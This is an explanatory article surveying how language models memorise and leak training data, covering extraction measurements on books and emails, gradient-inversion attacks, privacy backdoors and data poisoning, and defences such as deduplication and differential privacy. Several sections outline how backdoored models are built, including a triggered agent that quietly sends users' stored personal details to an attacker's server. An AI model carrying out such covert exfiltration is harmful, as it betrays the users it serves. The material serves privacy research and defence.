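On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, but repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%, so greedy decoding missed more in the larger model. It could also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B seemed to leak more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but it leaked less under repeated sampling, regardless of the number of attempts.

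The greedy test can exaggerate the risk when a user makes only a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the extraction rate reached the greedy rate only after about 169 attempts, when a passage counted only if it had at least a 99.9% chance of appearing within those attempts.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails that were not in the training data. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

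### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

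They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability that the model would produce the other 50, the ending. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one ending whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The table shows coverage at three thresholds and the number of attempts needed at each for a 95% chance of extracting an ending.

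| Model and book | 1% (299 attempts) | 10% (29 attempts) | 50% (5 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
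| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Even at the 0.1% threshold the researchers used for their main results, most of the books had less than 2% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular book the model memorised.

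High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that someone can extract a book continuously, because the test supplies a genuine prompt for every ending. For *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only six tokens from the first line and then fed its own output back to it. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step instead of one. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the software added the next chapter heading. This process produced a near-exact copy of the book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1.

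The book tests broadly confirm the earlier trends for model size and prompt length. Larger Llama models memorised more, and newer versions usually memorised more than older ones of similar size. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised coverage in Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. But the gains levelled off, and parts of some books never became extractable.

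A model's size doesn't reliably predict how much of a particular book it has memorised, or how it compares with models from other developers. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B memorised more of *Sandman Slim* than a Llama model almost six times as large. Llama 3.1 70B memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B memorised 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B memorised 5.8%. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so their models may have been trained on fewer copies. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but Ahmed and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that near-complete recall of some books continued into 2025.

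### Capacity in bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can hold about its training data in total. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. For a text *x*,

memorised bits = log₂ P-model(*x*) − log₂ P-reference(*x*)

and the result counts as zero if it is negative. A text that both models predict equally well adds nothing, however easily the trained model produces it.

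To find the maximum, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gave a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴, it would have memorised 600 of those bits. As they added strings, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space went unused.

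Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits, from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for its own family of models on random data. For small adapters added to existing models, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter in one case. The 3.6 figure therefore depends on the models and the training.

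Capacity limits the average but doesn't determine how a model divides its storage among texts. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. An 80,000-word novel takes up roughly 4 million bits even without compression, which is about 0.01% of that capacity. A model could therefore store many whole novels while retaining almost nothing specific about most of its training text. (This assumes that the figure, which comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, also applies to much larger ones.)

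Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated real web text. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages that the models completed fell until it almost equalled the share for unseen passages. They concluded that generalisation explained all the remaining "extractions". Their conclusion fits the low averages but doesn't explain the recall of *Harry Potter*, because popular books are widely quoted and copied, and the experiment had removed such repetition.

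### Comparing with text the model never saw

Morris and colleagues argue that a model's output does not by itself prove memorisation, since users can make a model produce almost any string. In an extreme case, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this with OLMo 2 32B Instruct in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. The model correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later. If they had tested only the training passages, it could have seemed that the model had memorised 70% of them.

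A model can sometimes match a passage by prediction alone. To measure how often this happens, researchers can run every extraction test on matched controls as well. These are passages of the same kind and length that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data was collected.

They turn this comparison into a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranking. It works as follows:

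1. Choose the passages to test and *N* matched controls.
2. Score all of them in the same way, for example by the probability that the model completes the passage exactly.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance of wrongly claiming that the model has memorised an unseen passage.
4. Calculate *K* = α(*N* + 1), rounded down, and set the threshold at the *K*-th highest control score.
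5. Claim memorisation only for passages that score above the threshold.

The test can also give each passage *s* a p-value:

p-value(*s*) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1)

A passage scores above the threshold exactly when its p-value is at most α. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, *K* is 5, so a passage must score higher than the fifth-best control. An unseen passage from the same source as the controls would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%.

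This guarantee applies to each passage separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at this level should still produce about five false claims. With only 5,000 controls, the test cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Given 50 tokens of each passage and using greedy decoding, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. The control figure is the false-positive rate, so about 24% of the training matches can be explained without memorisation, although the comparison can't identify which ones.

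With 50-token endings, the model succeeded on only 0.74% of training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

Long endings are harder to reproduce than short ones, but a success is much stronger evidence of memorisation. This contrast is clearer when the score is a probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token ending needed only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers found evidence of memorisation for 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones.

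The test's accuracy depends on its controls. If some of them contain old text, the threshold rises and the test misses memorised passages. It is more serious if the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, because the threshold is then too low and passages that are merely predictable can be counted as memorised.

### Memorised but out of reach

For a single book, there is no population of passages to sample, so Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as a control. They compared the whole of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) with his *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They scored every 50-token ending in both books with Llama 3.1 70B and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book.

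They first removed older material from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen. They left the older books unchanged, so quotations the model learned elsewhere can still increase those books' coverage.

The thresholds for the four pairs of books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the share of the text that the model had memorised was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one ending scored above the threshold. When the researchers raised each threshold 100,000-fold, the figures for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the result doesn't depend on borderline scores.

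These thresholds don't have the conformal test's guaranteed error rate, because each is the highest score found in one book, and neighbouring windows share most of their text. The thresholds also depend on the prompt. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found an ending in another new novel with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ when they used prompts of 200 tokens or more. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ would have wrongly labelled it as memorised, so a change in prompt length requires a new comparison.

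A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a passage's ending can be strong evidence of memorisation and still pose no practical risk from sampling. Hayes and colleagues' formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the ending, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second.

For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a text "extractably memorised" only if its score passes the matched threshold and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, rising to 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Methods other than random sampling may still extract some of the remaining memorised text. Cooper and colleagues note that a form of beam search can recover some low-probability endings with about as much computation as 20 samples.

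### What a failed extraction means

A failed extraction does not prove that a text was absent from the training data. The model may have trained on the text without memorising it, as happens with most training text, or it may have memorised the text but need a different prompt or more attempts to reproduce it. Most of *Beloved* could be extracted with 800-token prompts but not with 50-token ones, and ChatGPT failed to complete most of the memorised passages that Nasr and colleagues had already extracted from it. Proving that a developer did not use a book therefore requires other evidence, such as the training records.

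### Short passages and revealing prompts

Successful extractions can also mislead if the prompt supplies much of the answer. In a 2024 method, researchers search for a prompt that makes a model produce a target text, and count the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the target. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version to Llama 2 13B. A 14-token prompt produced a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But a 22-token prompt also produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt already contained several of the remark's words.

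The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but this method can't show it. Studies that count short matches without testing comparable unseen text have the same limitation. Cooper and colleagues place *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the 2026 study of models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels, in this group. Its coverage figures count matches as short as five words. A test on novels published after the models' training would show how much of that coverage comes from predictable phrasing.

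Ahmed and colleagues' book extractions are stronger evidence of memorisation, because the researchers counted only long passages and also tried the attack on a novel that the models couldn't have seen. One novel is too small a control to estimate an error rate, but a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of consecutive words of *Harry Potter* by chance.

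## Can a tampered model leak the data it is later trained on?

Prompting a finished model recovers only text it happened to memorise. An attacker can sometimes recover more by observing the updates made during training, or by planting a privacy backdoor that makes later training write private examples into the model's weights. Both methods work because each weight update depends directly on the input that caused it.

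### How a gradient reveals its input

Consider a single unit in a network. It multiplies the numbers in its input *x* by its weights *w*, adds a number *b* called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive:

output = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

When the unit is active, one training step changes the weights by *c* × *x* and the bias by *c*, where *c* depends on the error and the size of the step. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*. Suppose that the input is (2, −1, 3) and *c* is −0.05:

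- change in weights = (−0.10, 0.05, −0.15)
- change in bias = −0.05

The ratio is (2, −1, 3), which is the exact input. The attacker doesn't need to know the error or the step size.

Training software usually averages the changes over a batch of examples, which mixes the inputs. If the batch also contains the input (0, 3, 1) with a factor of −0.15, the average changes are (−0.05, −0.20, −0.15) for the weights and −0.10 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.5, 2, 1.5), a blend that matches neither input.

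Averaging only partly hides the inputs, though. A layer contains many units, and each mixes the same two inputs in different proportions. All their weight changes therefore lie in one plane, which in this example contains the points (*p*, *q*, *r*) where 5*p* + *q* = 3*r*. Both true inputs satisfy this equation, but a wrong guess such as (1, 1, 1) does not. An attacker with a list of possible inputs can test each one this way. The test stops working when the batch contains as many independent inputs as there are numbers in each input, because the mixtures then fill the whole space and every guess passes.

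### Recovering text in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant computes an update from its private data and sends only that update to a central server. The attacks in this setting assume a server that follows the rules but analyzes the updates it receives. The server already has the model because it distributes it to the participants.

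Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, looked for text that would produce the same gradient as the participant's text. Their software starts with random numbers in place of the word embeddings and adjusts them until the two gradients nearly match. This can recover the right words in the wrong order, because "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" may have similar gradients. The software therefore also tries moving words around, and keeps a new order if it lowers

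gradient mismatch + α × (how improbable the text is according to GPT-2)

where α sets the importance of natural wording. The attack assumes that the server knows each example's label, but with only two possible labels it could try both. Balunović and colleagues report that they were the first to recover text from batches of more than one example.

*DAGER* (2024) replaces this gradual search with the plane test. The inputs to a transformer's first attention layer are token embeddings, so the attacker can test each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at every position. The attacker then uses the gradient of the second attention layer to find which tokens belong together. In GPT-2, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can build each sentence one token at a time and discard wrong continuations. In BERT, that input depends on the whole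 sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences, which makes large batches impractical.

The following table gives the percentage overlap in individual words between the recovered and true text, for sentences from film reviews. All figures come from the experiments in *DAGER*, which compared the two attacks only on batches of up to eight sentences.

| Model | Sentences per batch | Balunović and colleagues | *DAGER* |
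|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 31.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 | 32 | – | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 | 64 | – | 2.8 |
| BERT | 1 | 64.7 | 100.0 |
| BERT | 8 | 27.3 | 37.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 128 | – | 99.7 |

The attack fails suddenly on GPT-2 because of the limit on the plane test. GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, so exact recovery requires a batch with fewer than 768 tokens in total. Llama-2 7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, which is enough for a batch of 128 of these sentences. A larger model can therefore reveal more text in a single update. The attack also recovered more than 99% of the words from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although only for batches of one sequence.

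Participants gain little protection from training for longer before sending their updates. On GPT-2, *DAGER* still recovered 95.4% of the words after ten passes over a participant's 16 sentences. It recovered 94–95% from Llama-2 when participants trained only adapters. However, the server must see each participant's update separately, because a combined update from many participants would probably contain too many tokens for exact recovery. *DAGER* leaves attacks on training with differential privacy to future work.

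### Weights that trap a training example

The publisher of a model normally doesn't see the updates made during fine-tuning, because customers download the model and train it in private. This training runs for thousands of steps, and later steps blur what earlier ones wrote into the weights. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) designed units that record one training example and then switch off, which protects the recording from the rest of the training.

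The publisher sets a unit's weights and bias so that only a small fraction of inputs will activate it. Suppose that a training example *x*₁ does so. The training step then changes the value that the unit calculates for any later input *x*:

new value = old value − *s* × (*x*₁ · *x* + 1)

Here *s* is the step size multiplied by the gradient at the unit. If the old value is 1, *x*₁ · *x* is 4 and *s* is 10, the new value is 1 − 10 × 5 = −49. The unit passes on only positive values, so its output is now zero. An inactive unit has no gradient, so further training does not change its weights. When the publisher gets the fine-tuned model back, they subtract the original weights and bias from the final ones, then divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias, as in the earlier example, to recover *x*₁.

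This works only if *s* is large and positive. Feng and Tramèr make it large by amplifying the unit's output until it outweighs the model's normal signals. The model then assigns the example to a roughly random class. If the class is wrong, *s* is positive and the trap closes. With *C* classes, this should happen with probability 1 − 1/*C*, or 98% of the time for 50 classes. If the model picks the right class, the trap stays open, records a mixture of examples and may damage the model.

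Transformers make the attack harder because they process each token separately. Independent traps would capture single words from many different sentences. Feng and Tramèr therefore built families of traps, in which each trap responds to one position in the same sentence. In BERT, these traps take up some of the layers and a third of the 768 numbers that represent each token.

The tampered BERT was fine-tuned to classify questions from a public training set of 5,452. The published results list 16 or 32 reconstructed sentences per run. Most of them closely match a training question, often with a few stray words at the end. Others are blends, such as "what discovered equity securities?", which combines a question about electricity with one about securities. Even 32 perfect reconstructions would be 0.6% of this dataset, but if the training data were medical records, leaking those of 32 patients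 would still be serious.

Feng and Tramèr overstate these results when they claim in their abstract that reconstruction has "a guaranteed success". They report only runs in which the fine-tuned model remained usable. They also used the victim's own data to set how easily the traps would activate, with loose settings to imitate an attacker who has only similar public data. Tampering can also make the model less accurate. An image transformer with traps reached 82.6% accuracy on its new task, compared with 95.0% for the original model, so a customer might choose another model.

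For text, this attack requires the final weights, so it mainly threatens customers who publish or otherwise share their fine-tuned weights. The researchers recovered a training image with fewer than 10,000 queries, but from a small network that accepted arbitrary numbers as input. A text service accepts only tokens, so the same search would not work there. The text experiments also cover only classifiers with every weight fine-tuned, so they don't show that the traps would work in a chatbot or with adapters.

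### Privacy guarantees on a tampered model

Differential privacy limits how much a model can leak about each training example, even if the model has been tampered with. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who watches every training step. Many researchers presumed that someone who sees only the finished model would learn much less, so they considered loose limits safe enough.

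Feng and Tramèr tested this assumption on a small image classifier, with most of its layers fixed during fine-tuning. They set the weights so that training on a chosen record would strongly change a few of them, while other records would leave those few unchanged apart from the noise. An attacker could then query the finished model with that record to estimate the change. The leakage was 64% to 73% of the permitted limit, ε, depending on the setting.

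At the loosest setting, ε = 8, the effective ε is about 5.8, so some results would be roughly 300 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. Feng and Tramèr calculated these figures from the backdoor's design and did not confirm them with repeated attacks. The experiment shows little about how much an ordinary language model leaks, but it removes the main justification for a loose limit when the model comes from an untrusted publisher.

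### Backdoors that need only queries

A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), studies a publisher who can only query the fine-tuned model. The publisher already has a list of records and wants to know which ones the customer trained on. The attack therefore strengthens membership inference and doesn't reconstruct any text.

Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to memorise the records on the list. To keep the model useful, the publisher also trains it on ordinary text, and minimises

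α × (average error on ordinary text) + (1 − α) × (average error on listed records)

with α set to 0.75 in the main experiments. If the customer's data include a listed record, fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of it. The model gradually forgets the other records on the list. After fine-tuning, the publisher measures how well the model predicts each record, and the gap between the two groups is much wider than in an untampered model.

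Wen and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, using personal details from a public privacy dataset. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the absent records, it identified 4.9% of the records in the training data when the model was clean and 87.4% when it was tampered with. The model's error on ordinary text was the same in both cases, so the customer would not have noticed the tampering by measuring it. However, each planted record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, and a record that appears once would probably be harder to detect.

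If an attacker tests a long list of people and few of them are in the training data, even a 1% false-positive rate would make many of the matches false, as with Microsoft's backdoor scanner. A match would be much stronger evidence if the attacker started with a short list of likely members.

The attack's success depends partly on the customer's choices, which the attacker doesn't control. When the customer trained only an adapter, the detection rate fell to 32.6% on the tampered model, compared with 2.0% on a clean one. Combining an adapter with 4-bit weights reduced the tampered model's rate to 4.9%. When the service revealed only the five most likely tokens and their probabilities, the detection rate was still 44.8%. The tampering also exposed records from the same dataset that were not on the publisher's list, with a detection rate of 66.4%.

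Wen and colleagues found that the attack improved membership inference on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Feng and Tramèr's text experiments used BERT, a much smaller model. The 2025 paper *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* describes a more direct attack, in which a backdoor in an open model lets its publisher steal the text used for fine-tuning.

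### Indexing the training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training process can also make a model store particular training samples and return them on request, as Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) showed in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*. Each trigger works as an index entry for one sample, so the attacker can retrieve the samples in order. Unlike in ordinary extraction, the attacker knows which inputs to use and can expect the output to be a real sample.

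Most of the experiments concern image models. A classifier's output is too small to hold a picture, so the attack retrieves the picture in small patches and reassembles them. Luzon and colleagues hid 5,000 images in image transformers, which lowered classification accuracy by about 9%. They also report stealing thousands of samples, using one query for each complete text, from a language model that a company had fine-tuned on an infected training set.

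This attack needs only queries once the model is in use, but it requires much more access beforehand than a privacy backdoor does, because the attacker has to alter the customer's training data or training code. Altering the code is more worrying because malicious code can attach an index to records the attacker has never seen, whereas someone who only contributes data can presumably index only the records they already have. Indexing their own records may still be useful to data owners, who could later use the index to show that someone had trained on those records without permission.

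Attackers can also increase leakage without building an index. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues poisoned a dataset to expose records that other people had contributed. Wen and colleagues describe the attack as adding mislabelled examples to the training data, which makes membership inference more successful. This probably works because the false labels make the true record an exception, which the model gets right only if it trained on that record.

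The effect on text extraction seems smaller. Luzon and colleagues cite an earlier attack that poisoned a language model and revealed 6 to 8 bits of information. For a secret of nine random digits, that would narrow a billion candidates to about 4 to 16 million. Wen and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can add to the sensitive dataset, because developers usually curate their fine-tuning data and would probably remove mislabelled examples.

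### Agents that send out live data

A backdoored model can also leak private data that it never trained on. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei considered an attacker who publishes a model fine-tuned for a particular profession. A user runs it as an agent with web search and a memory of past conversations. When the user's question contains the trigger, the agent looks up personal details stored in its memory and sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like an ordinary search request. It also answers the question, so the user may notice nothing.

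Zhang and Pei tested three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. In every configuration, the backdoor made the model call the memory tool and then the attacker's server on more than 94% of triggered questions. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%. The experiments used invented user data in an isolated environment. The paper also estimates how much an attacker could collect over a longer conversation, but it assumes that the user keeps cooperating, and no real users took part.

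This attack steals live data rather than reconstructing training data, because the stolen details were never in the training set. The model's weights encode only the behaviour of looking up the details and sending them out. An attacker with the weights but no access to the user's system could recover none of the details, whereas Feng and Tramèr's attacker could read training examples from the weights alone. The defences also differ. Differential privacy during fine-tuning would not protect details that the agent reads later. The user could stop the leak by blocking requests to unapproved servers, but this would not protect a training record already stored in the weights.

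## What protects training data, and at what cost?

Developers can clean the data before training, limit each record's influence during training, or try to stop the finished model from repeating what it memorised. Only the second approach comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it makes the model noticeably less capable.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

When models repeat training text, it is usually text that occurs many times in the data, so the protection with the least downside is to delete the extra copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues tested this on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). C4's compilers had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence still occurred more than 61,000 times.

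The researchers tried two methods. One deletes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, which it finds by sorting the text so that identical passages are adjacent. The other deletes whole documents that nearly match another. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of C4 and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens in copied passages of at least 50 tokens.

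| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplicating the training data reduced how often models copied from it by a factor of roughly 6 to 14, without making them worse at predicting new text. It also shrank the datasets by up to 19%, which reduced the compute needed for training.

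In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated a million texts from each of two language models, one trained on the original data and the other on the same data with repeated strings removed. The first model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, and the second reproduced 68,090. They also found, in several models, that a sequence with ten copies in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Removing most of the copies therefore helps even if a few remain.

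Some do remain, because software can't compare every pair of documents in full. Lee and colleagues' software first estimates *s*, the number of five-word sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. It selects the pair for a closer comparison with probability

1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This is 99.5% at *s* = 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 1.6% at 0.6. Many near-duplicates are machine-written pages that differ only in names, places or dates, and a short page with several such changes can easily fall below the cutoff. Exact matching also misses these pages if the changes leave no shared run of 50 tokens. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that the deduplicated models memorise less, but consider any deduplication method for hundreds of gigabytes of text necessarily imperfect.

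Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything. Kandpal and colleagues found that, on average, membership inference did little better than chance on passages that appeared once in the training data. But when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of text outside the training data, the best score still identified 10% of the single-copy passages that the model had generated, 100 times as many as guessing would.

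To remove a password that appears only once in training data, developers have to recognize it as a password. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that labels personal details in text so that developers can remove them. On one benchmark, according to company figures in *OpenAI lance Privacy Filter*, a French news report, it found 98.04% of the personal details, and 94.04% of its flags were correct. At that detection rate, a dataset with a million personal details would still contain about 19,600 of them after filtering. The filter would miss some people's details more often than others'. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* lists weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledges, including rare or regional names and text in languages other than English.

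### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy protects a record whether or not anyone recognises it as sensitive. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means that training produces almost the same range of models with or without the record. The term δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that break this limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this definition and states that later computation can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. An attacker who prompts, jailbreaks or fine-tunes the finished model therefore learns no more about the record than the limit allows.

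The usual training method changes how software combines gradients:

1. It calculates the gradient *g* of each example separately.
2. It clips any gradient longer than a set length *C*, by multiplying *g* by min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the number of examples in the batch.

With *C* = 1, an unusual record's gradient of length 20 is cut to length 1, while an ordinary record's gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged. The noise then hides whether any single record contributed. For a given noise setting, the amount of noise doesn't grow with batch size, so patterns that thousands of examples share stand out more clearly in large batches.

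Suppose that a record contains a four-digit code, with all 10,000 values equally likely, and that the code appears nowhere else. Let *S* be the set of models that lead the attacker to guess the code correctly. If training left the record out, the model would hold no information about the code and the attacker would succeed with probability 1/10,000. At ε = 2, the definition therefore gives

P(correct guess) ≤ e² × 0.0001 + δ ≈ 0.074% + δ

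Any attack, including one that nobody has invented yet, is at most about 7.4 times as likely to succeed as a blind guess.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the code appears in several records. Each record containing it multiplies the limit on the attacker's chance by e^ε, so *k* records multiply it by e^(*k*ε). Ignoring the small δ terms, the limit is 0.55% with two copies, 4.0% with three and 29.8% with four. With five, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The attacker's actual chance may be lower than these limits, but the strength of the differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record.

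### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released the 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma as the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

A sequence is not the same as a person or a document. The software splits long documents across several sequences and could include one document up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate sequence, so the four-digit code in a document used seven times would have no guarantee. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model should learn essentially nothing about a fact that occurs in one sequence but can learn a fact that occurs in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a unit when developers can tell which data belongs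 to which user.

To test memorisation, the team took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact copies and none within 10% of the original, which suggests that the true rate for randomly chosen passages is below about 3 in a million. All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which had no such protection, had memorised detectable amounts.

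A model would be unlikely to memorise most random passages anyway. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.9% for Gemma2-2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

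This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. Google hasn't released the training data, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that it contained these passages, and they had no comparison with text the model couldn't have seen. Some matches may be good predictions, but one was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which a model can't work out from the first half. Private training may explain only part of the gap with Gemma2-2B, which was trained on the same mixture but has about twice as many parameters.

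An audit that varies the number of copies would separate these effects better. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers fine-tune VaultGemma and three other models on canaries repeated 1, 10 or 50 times. One training condition isolates clipping, because clipping may reduce memorisation even without noise.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

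VaultGemma's developers estimate that it performs about as well as models from five years earlier. The table compares its percentage scores on three standard tests with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
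| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Gemma 3 also uses a newer design and training method, so privacy isn't the only difference. Still, the relative loss is largest on trivia, as one would expect, because clipping and noise affect an obscure public fact as much as a private detail that appears equally rarely.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that when private models have failed to learn a fact, they often invent one instead of leaving it out. They had models write Wikipedia-style articles and checked what share of the claims matched the real articles. On science topics, the differentially private VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for Gemma2-2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles postdate its release.

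Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 articles. On articles about recent AI products, accuracy was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% without seeing the articles, so training at ε = 8 did not improve accuracy. Human reviewers found a wider gap between the private and non-private models at ε = 16. In a sample of the better articles, the real article supported 32% of the private model's claims and 54% of the non-private model's.

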